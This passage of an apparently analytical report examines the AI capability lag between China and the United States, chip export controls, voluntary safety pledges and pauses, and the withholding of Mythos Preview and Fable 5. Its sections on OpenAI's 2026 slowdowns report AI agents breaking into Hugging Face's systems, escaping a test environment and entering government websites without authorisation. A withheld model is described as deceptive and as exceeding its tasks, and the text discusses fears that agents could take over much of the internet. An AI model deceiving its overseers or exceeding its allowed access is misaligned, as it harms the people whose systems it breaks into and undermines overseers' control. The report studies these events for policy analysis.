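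Uneven progress can account for the rest. The American record rose 8.3 points in the five months from October 2025 to March 2026, compared with less than six at the trend rate. After such a burst, a follower is many points behind, even though the leader was at the same level quite recently. When progress is slow, a small gap in points can mean a long lag.

Percentages are an even worse measure of the lag, because the ECI has no natural zero. Kimi K3 scored 3% below Claude Fable 5, the American leader at the time. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but if it had put them at 30 and 50, the same gap would be 8%. Converting either percentage into months would also require knowing how fast scores rise.

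The choice of tasks can reverse a ranking. Kimi K3 won a contest for building web pages, where people vote for the result they prefer. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that it scored about 39% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics, while some American models came close to 90%. scaling01 calculated K3's lag on a second index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and got 1.2 to 1.6 months, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary ECI score. Tasks for agents and short programming problems made up 58% of that second index, so it is a reasonable guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to work such as mathematical research.

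The same problem affects K3.1 Pro, the improved version of K3 that Moonshot launched in October 2026. It had no published ECI score by early December. It scored 55 points on Artificial Analysis' index, fourth in the world, according to the index's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on that index. But K3.1 Pro solved only 16.7% of the tasks on a test of the judgement expected from senior software engineers, in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* collection, while GPT-6 Astra solved 31.1%.

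Its distance from the leaders also changed quickly. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that at the launch, Artificial Analysis expected the new model to cut the gap between open and closed models from 12 points to three. Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. The same article reports that on yet another index, K3.1 Pro matched an American model after 93 days. Averaging over at least a year of releases would give a more stable figure, because a comparison made just after a launch mostly reflects which developer has just released a model.

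### Models that nobody outside can test

An index covers only models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI warns that this may understate the lag, since leading developers do not always release their best models. The effect depends on the kind of lag, and the backward-looking figure changes only if an unreleased model was the first to reach the follower's level.

Mythos Preview has an estimated ECI of 161, well above K3's, according to scaling01, which also reports that Anthropic's employees had access to a version from 24 February 2026, nine days before OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro. If that version was already as good as the announced one, the United States reached K3's level nine days earlier than the public record suggests, and K3's lag is 4.7 months instead of 4.4. Hidden models could change the gap in ability much more, because they may be far ahead of anything on the index.

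Chinese developers also have unreleased models, so measuring the lag from when each side's models were finished, rather than released, would not necessarily lengthen it. scaling01 suspects that American companies test for safety more thoroughly before release, which might add about a month. Nobody has published the completion dates needed to settle this.

### Followers that face no chip rules

Companies that trail without being subject to the controls offer one way to judge how much of the lag the controls caused. The French company Mistral can buy Nvidia's best chips, but its Large 2 model was three and a half months behind the American frontier in July 2024, counting from when an American model first reached the same score. Medium 3 was almost eight months behind in May 2025, and Medium 3.5 was 16 months behind in April 2026.

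Some American companies trail as well. The table applies the same calculation to recent models on Epoch AI's index.

| Developer | Model | Release | ECI | Months behind | Subject to the chip rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, China | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 | Yes |
| Meta, United States | Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 155.2 | 5.9 | No |
| xAI, United States | Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 156.2 | 6.2 | No |
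| Mistral, France | Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 142.5 | 16.3 | No |

Meta and xAI have spent heavily on chips, yet both were slightly further behind than Moonshot. A lag of four to eight months therefore does not prove that chip controls work. Companies with unrestricted access to chips also fall that far behind, for reasons such as a late start, weaker research or a product that does not need the best model.

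The controls may still have an effect despite this comparison. Moonshot is in the table because it was the most successful of many Chinese developers, while Mistral was included as the main European one. China also has more AI researchers and competing companies than Europe, and its government treats AI as a priority. scaling01 thinks that Europe has the money and talent but has shown no serious interest in competing. If so, we can infer little from Mistral's lag about what a determined country with enough chips could do. Without the controls, China might be level with the United States by now, or even ahead.

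The score for Mistral's Medium 3.5 is also uncertain, and the model may not have been the largest Mistral could build. Even at the top of the margin of error, it would be a year behind.

### What timing can and cannot show

The ECI can't be used to compare the lag before and after the rules, because its data begin in January 2023, three months after the first rule. The nearest substitute is the 14 months Chinese developers took to match GPT-4. For about seven of those months, they could legally buy Nvidia's H800, which calculated as fast as the unrestricted H100, so the longest lag on record arose while the rules on finished chips were at their weakest.

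The lag became shorter as the rules became stricter. This may be because Chinese companies were new to large language models in 2023 and had a great deal to learn from work already done elsewhere. They would probably have caught up over the following year under any chip policy, and perhaps faster under a looser one. The shorter lag also fits the view that the controls backfired by forcing Chinese developers to be efficient, but the first explanation is simpler.

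Stockpiles make the timing even less clear, because an H800 bought in 2023 can still help train a model in 2026. Chinese companies also had H20s, the dies from TSMC, and smuggled and rented chips. Even DeepSeek-R1, which came out more than two years after the first rule, is weak evidence of what Chinese developers can do once those supplies run down.

The lag in the table of Chinese records changed too irregularly to attribute to a single rule. Measured from the trend line, it grew from about two months in January 2025 to more than seven a year later. The American government banned the H20 during that period, in April 2025, but the ban lasted only about four months. The lag had shrunk again by July 2026, although only about 40,000 licensed H200s had reached mainland China by November. R1 also appeared in January 2025, just after reasoning models had arrived, when a follower could gain a lot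 from copying one idea.

Supporters of the controls expect the effect to appear later. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that the controls may eventually have a larger effect if training clusters keep growing. Matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, more electricity and harder engineering.

If this is right, the lag should grow along with the American advantage in computing power. Applied to McGuire's projections of Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's, the formula for converting compute into time shows how large an effect to look for:

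- From 5% in 2025 to 4% in 2026, Nvidia's advantage grows from 20 to 25 times, which should add ln(25 / 20) / ln(27) = 0.07 years, or about 0.8 months.
- From 4% in 2026 to 2% in 2027, the advantage doubles, which should add about 2.5 months.

The first change is too small to detect. A new release can move the measured lag by almost three months in a day, and the margin of error on K3's score alone allows a lag anywhere from three to seven months. So it is no evidence against the controls that the lag did not grow between 2025 and 2026. The doubling would be easier to see in an average over all of 2027, if smuggling, rentals and licensed sales did not make up the difference.

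### What Chinese developers say, and what follows

Chinese executives' complaints about the chip shortage are in one respect better evidence than a comparison of scores, because the executives know what their companies would do with more chips. But by blaming U.S. policy for a late model, an executive can avoid blaming the research team, and limited capital also contributes to the shortage, as Chan pointed out. The complaints are evidence that the controls cause some delay, but almost none include an estimate in months.

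Together with these statements, the high prices of smuggled chips make it unlikely that the rules caused no delay. China's best models trail American ones by four to eight months, which is a rough upper limit on the delay unless China would have overtaken the United States without the rules.

Meta and xAI trail by about as much as Chinese developers do, so this evidence doesn't support the popular argument that the controls caused the lag. It also doesn't support the popular argument that a strong Chinese model proves the controls failed, because nobody knows how good the model would have been with more chips. K3 set a record for China, but OpenAI and Anthropic had both already released models with higher ECI scores. To isolate the effect of the rules, an assessor would need to know how much compute each Chinese developer had, how it divided that compute between experiments, training and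 customers, and which projects it gave up, but companies keep most of this secret.

### Whether a few months matter

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argues that the value of a delay depends on how far AI advances during it. If superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all cognitive tasks, were only a few years away and needed the best chips, holding China back for that long could give American companies a permanent and decisive advantage. Strict controls would then be worth large sacrifices. If progress is slowing down, a follower soon has models that are just as useful, and the controls mainly reduce American chipmakers' sales in the world's largest market. Brookings favoured the looser policy on the H200 because it thought progress had plateaued.

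That premise has not held up. The highest ECI score rose from 156.2 when the article appeared in late February 2026 to 162.5 by 9 June. Brookings also cited GLM-5, a Z.AI model that it described as relying entirely on Chinese chips, as evidence that the controls had limited effect. GLM-5 may have been close to the leaders in programming, but it was almost ten months behind by ECI score. Z.AI's next version, in April, was less than five months behind.

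The conditional part of the argument still holds even though its premise is false. A lead of a few months is worth more if AI can soon speed up its own development or give one side a military advantage that the other cannot reverse than if the main benefits come slowly, as businesses learn to use the technology. Chatham House takes the latter view, stressing that countries also compete over how quickly they get AI into use, often with smaller models that do not need the most advanced chips.

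The faster AI improves, the larger the capability gap a given lag represents. scaling01 notes that the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need, has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means the leader's model can handle tasks about twice as long, and a lag of eight months means four times as long. How much this matters depends on the task. An attacker may gain a great deal from a model that can complete one more stage of an intrusion, while a company that drafts letters with AI may not notice the difference.

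CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* objects to judging the controls by their effect on the chip trade, because their purpose is to limit access to the computing power behind advanced AI. It says the number of chips used for a leading training run could rise from about 25,000 in 2023 to millions by 2030. This answers the complaint about lost sales only if computing power remains as important to advanced AI as the paper expects, which Chatham House disputes.

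RAND makes a different reply, which does not depend on superintelligence. It argues that focusing on whether China can match the best American model overlooks the advantage of having more chips to run models on. If both countries had equally good models but American companies had ten times the computing power, those companies could run about ten times as many copies at once to write software, analyse intelligence or do research. RAND describes this as having ten times as many AI workers. The advantage would persist after China caught up in quality, and it would matter most if AI systems could do a large share of a country's work.

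The ratio is lower for chips already installed, and extra copies help less where people, laboratories or factories are the bottleneck. A chip shortage can still hurt a country whose models are nearly as good as its rivals'. Moonshot's K3 was only about four months behind on the ECI, but the company had to stop taking new subscriptions four days after launching it.

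## Testing whether voluntary pledges slow anything

A voluntary pledge can delay a capability only by slowing the companies that would have had it first, whereas chip export controls slow those trying to catch up. Most pledges since 2023 promise testing and disclosure, which don't necessarily delay a release, and only a few include a promise to stop.

### What the joint pledges rule out

To judge whether a pledge could cause any delay, a reader needs to know who signed it, what actions it rules out, what triggers the restriction, who checks compliance, and what would release a company from its promise.

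Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made commitments at the White House in July 2023, and nine more joined over the next year. Their promises included having internal and outside experts look for dangerous behaviour in new models before release, protecting unreleased weights from theft, and reporting what their models could and could not do. The commitments covered only models more powerful than the best available in mid-2023. They named no inspector and were to last until regulation covered the same issues. They did not prevent a company from releasing a model that had done badly in the tests.

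At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further. Each promised to publish a framework defining intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those levels. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. Among Chinese developers, Zhipu (now Z.AI) signed at the summit and MiniMax joined later, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba did not sign.

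The newest joint pledge is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. Under the text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to disclosing known risks and to supporting independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also commit to having mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use, but the text does not specify when they must use them. The signers also commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which could constrain them in countries that have such standards.

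The Dutch government lists nine companies as signers of the Paris Call, while *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ten. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

### The companies' own promises to stop

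The most specific promises are in the frameworks companies write for themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. It needs safeguards during development too, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified them.

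The 2025 revision also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The reasoning is that one company's restraint protects nobody once a dangerous capability is available elsewhere. That is sound, but the provision allows the least careful leading developer to lower OpenAI's standard.

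Other companies made similar promises. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on other developers adopting similar ones. Meta promised in February 2025 to stop developing any model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce.

Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outpaced its safety procedures. Anthropic removed the commitment to pause in February 2026, in a revision that *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls the policy's most significant update yet.

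Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans, which include a safety roadmap and risk reports with provisions for external review. The company told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) emphasised transparency and accountability, and said it had learned about the old policy's shortcomings. Time magazine reported in February that Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if its leaders believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, still has an appendix on commitments that depend on competitors.

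People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one contributor grants that it was easy to think Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and blames the company for that impression. Another replies that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers consider the revision a broken commitment, and that some of them conclude that no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything.

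That conclusion goes too far, because companies do sometimes hold models back. But Anthropic could cancel its promise by publishing a new version, and did so after 29 months, when competition had made the promise harder to keep. A promise of this kind is therefore evidence of what a company intends now, and should be given less weight the longer the period being assessed.

| Pledge | Does it require stopping? | Trigger | Who decides | Way out |
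|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | No | None | Each company | Lapses once regulation covers the same issues |
| Seoul, 2024 | Yes, development or deployment | Risk above a threshold the company set | Each company | The company can revise its thresholds |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Yes, further development | "Critical" capability before OpenAI has specified safeguards | OpenAI | A rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
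| Anthropic, until February 2026 | Yes, training | Capability ahead of the required safeguards | Anthropic | The company can revise the policy |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Yes, in narrow circumstances | Anthropic leads the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe | Anthropic | Loss of the lead |
| Paris Call, 2026 | No, only the ability to stop | None | Each company, with outside evaluators "where appropriate" | Vague wording |

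### Whether companies keep their word

The most systematic check of the White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues. They turned the eight commitments into a scoring rubric and graded all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero.

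A company may score zero because it neglected security or because it disclosed nothing about its security. The low scores are therefore better evidence of poor transparency than of poor security. They still matter for the spread of capabilities, because someone who steals a withheld model's weights does not have to wait for its release.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, has experts grade companies on a broader range of safety practices. In its December 2025 index, no company scored above a C+ overall or above a D for its plans to prevent an AI catastrophe. The institute's views may influence what it measures, but the index covers Chinese developers and others that never joined the White House commitments.

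Critics have also accused companies of breaking particular promises. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available that March and published safety information about it only weeks later.

None of this evidence measures delay. A company could earn a perfect score for testing and disclosure without delaying any model, or a poor score despite postponing one for months if it explained little. To find out whether a pledge slowed anything, an assessor has to look for models that a company trained or released later than planned.

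### The limit set by developers outside a pledge

Even if every signer keeps a pledge, it can delay a new capability by no more than the signers' lead over the best developer outside the pledge. Suppose the signers are four months ahead. They reach capability level A in month 0 and would reach a higher level, B, in month 6, but they stop all development for six months after reaching A, so they would now reach B in month 12. If the best outside developer stays four months behind the signers' original schedule, it reaches B in month 10, and the pledge has delayed B by four months.

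| | Level A | Level B |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders without a pause | Month 0 | Month 6 |
| Leaders with a six-month pause | Month 0 | Month 12 |
| Outsider at its usual pace | Month 4 | Month 10 |
| First developer to get there, with the pause | Month 0 | Month 10 |

The six-month pause delays level B by four months, from month 6 to month 10. The other two months add no delay, but they leave the leaders two months behind the outsider when they resume work. The same limit applies if the leaders finish a model and withhold it for six months. The public can get a comparable model from the outsider after four months, if the outsider releases it.

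Slowing down instead of stopping does not raise the limit on how long the leaders can delay the frontier. If they work at half speed, the outsider, who started four months behind, catches up after eight months. The leaders have made four months of progress in that time, so the delay is still four months.

However, the outsider may also slow down if it depends on distilling the leaders' models or copying their methods. Suppose it starts four months behind and works at half speed during a six-month pause. It makes three months of progress and is still one month behind when the leaders resume, so the pause delays level B by the full six months. The delay therefore depends on how long the outsider would take to catch up during a pause, which could be longer than its measured lag.

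China's best models trail America's by roughly four to eight months, so a pause that bound every American company might delay the frontier by about that much. Even if the Paris Call required a pause, the longest delay it could cause would be much shorter, because Google did not sign it and the signers' lead over Google is probably small. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to reach the level of the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, in November 2025.

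In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a careful company can change what its competitors do, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. If this works, a pledge that starts with one company can bring in others and so raise its own limit. But Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause was that competition was pushing the other way. Recruitment may well spread practices such as publishing a risk report, but it is less likely to persuade a rival to give up months of sales.

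### When OpenAI slowed down in 2026

The best evidence that companies will slow themselves down comes from OpenAI. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, announced a slowdown and gave two reasons for it. In July, during an internal test, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks.

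OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. OpenAI also tightened its monitoring to require an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. The company said the monitoring used compute equal to about 20% of the inference compute being monitored, 刘 (2026) reports in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. Chief executive Sam Altman still expected a new model soon but said the pause would affect later releases.

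This is the closest match between a written trigger and a slowdown, since the framework promises stricter treatment of Critical models during development. But the Hugging Face break-in might have led to a pause even without a framework, and outsiders could not check the reasons for the pause. Some commentators quoted by 刘 suspected that companies could use safety as an excuse when a training run was going badly.

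OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September. Later that month, it paused training of its latest models again (Yonhap, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*, 2026). It had disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, sometimes by entering government websites without authorisation. According to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), training would resume only once OpenAI was confident that it had additional safeguards.

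On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that in tests the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond its assigned tasks without checking back for instructions. OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

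OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, about seven weeks after it announced the decision. But customers would only have received GPT-6.1 in October, so they waited two to six weeks longer for a model at least that good. Anyone who could get an equally good model from another company waited less.

Even those two to six weeks of delay may not have resulted from a pledge. Jain cited the company's standards, not a promise made at the White House or in Seoul. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, because businesses have little use for an agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while companies faced pressure over the misuse of their models.

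A shortage of chips may also have made waiting cheaper, because a company that cannot serve all its customers loses less revenue by postponing another popular model. Earlier in September, heavy use of Astra had forced OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). The GPT-6.1 case shows that a leading developer will hold back a model that fails its tests, but it doesn't show that a written promise caused the delay.

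### What continues inside the company

A developer that withholds a model can keep using it. This limits the safety benefit, because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) points out that the model that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July had not been released.

A developer can also use a withheld model internally to speed up work on its next one. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. Withholding a model may therefore increase the leader's advantage while the public sees no progress.

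On 30 November, Anthropic addressed internal use directly. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, as Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports. The wait costs much less than 14 days of progress, because researchers go on working with the previous model. If the new model would make research s times as fast, a wait of w days costs

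delay = w × (1 − 1/s)

| Speed-up from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

The longer waits are the ones Amodei proposes for legislation, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The speed-ups are illustrative, since nobody outside Anthropic knows how much a new model accelerates its research. The restriction slows research most when each model is a large improvement on the last, which is also when self-improvement would be most dangerous.

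Anthropic also postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* that, according to Amodei, no safety or security incident prompted the delay, and the company would wait longer if its safeguards were not ready by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which would be a different measure because a company can withhold finished models while it trains new ones.

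It is too early to say how much later the next model will arrive. If the remaining steps take as long as planned, the model will be at least six weeks late. But Anthropic could use the extra time and chips for experiments that make the training run more efficient, and so make up part of the delay.

### The calls for coordinated pacing

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier" within a day or so of its publication on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison gives a later count of 1,324 and names OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers.

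The statement does not commit anyone to slowing down. OpenAI endorsed it, saying the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Mowshowitz defends early preparation in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, arguing that companies and governments that wait for an emergency may be unable to coordinate or may have to use much worse methods.

Axios compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. All of them might prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but each gains customers by continuing while the others slow down and loses them by slowing down alone. Each therefore has a reason to continue whatever the others do. Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, though Siddiqui notes that the companies might find it hard to agree.

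In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that month, Amodei explained why he had come to favour a slowdown. He wrote that in 2023 models had been too weak for researchers to learn much from extra time, but that they were now capable enough to show how alignment fails. Since about the summer, they had also been speeding up the development of their successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

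He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of development.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, with attention to how anyone would verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. That step addresses the weakness in most earlier pledges, which is that the company making the promise also judges whether it has kept it. The second step needs government help because, as Amodei notes, some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult. Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they sell, and an agreement to postpone better products could be seen as that kind of agreement.

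His second essay, in November, therefore outlines legislation. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to control the pace of frontier development. A law would change the companies' incentives by penalising any that continued while others slowed down. It would also prevent companies from dropping a commitment by publishing a new version of their own policy, which is the easiest way out of a voluntary pledge.

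Some pledges have already served as models for law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for failing to follow it. This makes a company's own promises enforceable, but the company still writes them and may loosen them as long as it publishes and explains the change. The law therefore does little to prevent a revision like Anthropic's.

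In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leader could benefit from rules that hold back its competitors. That is a reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the rules, but it does not show that a slowdown would be a mistake. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

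Amodei rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also says coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. That is hard to reconcile with a gain of one or two years unless China also slows down, because a law that bound only American companies would have the same limit as a pledge.

This is why he combines pacing with strict export controls. If the controls lengthen the American lead, American companies can slow down for longer before they lose it. By the earlier estimate, taking away every chip that Chinese companies rent abroad would add about 1.3 months to their lag, so American companies could slow down on their own for about 1.3 months longer without losing the lead.

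## Timing how fast withheld capabilities spread

When a developer withholds a finished model, outsiders can measure how long other people wait for an equivalent. This wait is easier to date than a lag on a general index because it starts with an announcement and ends with a release. How much of the wait counts as delay caused by the withholding depends on what each group could have used if the developer had released the model immediately.

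### GPT-2 and LLaMA

OpenAI provided the first well-known case in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. It announced the model in February but, citing the risk of misuse, published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, almost nine months after the announcement. But in August, two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already published a model of the same size, which they trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI therefore delayed public access to a comparable model by about six months. When it released the full model, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have prevented some misuse, or GPT-2 may have been too weak to do much harm.

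Meta's restrictions on access to LLaMA lasted a week. In late February 2023, Meta offered the model's weights to researchers who applied for them, and on 3 March someone posted the files on an internet forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down but could not recall the ones people had already downloaded. The cost of training a rival model did not slow the spread, because Meta had given outsiders the weights themselves.

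### Mythos Preview and its American rivals

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected outside organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. It considered the model unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of such flaws. Under Project Glasswing, these organisations were to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic backed the work with up to $100 million in credits for using its models.

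Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one scale, a specialised version of Epoch's general index. On this scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. The benchmarks mostly measured how well a model writes exploits. The evidence for a large jump in the ability to find flaws was weaker.

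OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and it seemed to have caught up with an early version of Mythos Preview. On the hardest set of short hacking tasks from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% and the early Mythos Preview solved 68.6%, according to Digital Today. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, which AISI tested in May, completed a simulated attack on a company network in six out of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 had completed it in two out of ten. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

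Epoch AI explains that the Glasswing partners had the stronger version all along. Scores on several of the benchmarks people used to compare the two models were also too close to the maximum to show much difference. On Epoch AI's cyber index in October, GPT-5.5 scored 162, Mythos Preview 165, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, launched in September, 171. Customers of another American company therefore had a slightly weaker model within a month and a clearly stronger one after about five.

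Anthropic's own customers waited two months, until 9 June, when the company released two models with the same weights, as the security blog ai.rud.is (2026) notes. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had broader safeguards that blocked risky requests. Claude Mythos 5, which was modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, went to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, according to Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). The public could now use the model for ordinary work, but only the safeguards prevented them from using its hacking skills.

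### The export order of 12 June

The Commerce Department intervened three days after Fable 5 became available. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the department's letter of 12 June, which required a licence for any foreign user, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not sort its users by nationality in that time, so it withdrew both new models worldwide.

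Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic gave a narrower account, according to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, saying that the government was worried about a possible way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards and had given the company no detailed written support for its position. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

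The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Lutnick rescinded the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, and that the company said it would restore access the next day. The models had been offline for 18 days.

Most customers lost little, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and its competitors' models stayed available. Users who had already built Fable 5 into their work were worse off. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. Some defenders waited less than 18 days, because the Commerce Department authorised release to specific trusted partners before it lifted the order.

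The order did little to delay the foreign intelligence services it targeted, because it denied them use of the model for 18 days and the model then returned with the same weights. The added safeguards may have mattered more, if they closed the gap that had worried officials.

The order may also have interrupted Moonshot's alleged distillation of Fable 5 for Kimi K3. K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5, which was online for about 19 of those days. If the allegation is right, the order roughly halved the time Moonshot had to collect data. Nobody outside Moonshot can say whether K3 would have been better without the order.

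The government may not be able to repeat the order easily. The Harvard Law Review says it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when it answers a foreign user's prompt. Allied governments also learned that the US government can cut off a closed model overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to hedge against this with open-weight models, which no government can withdraw. An order meant to slow the spread of a capability may therefore increase demand for models that make it permanently available.

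### AISI's comparison of open and closed models

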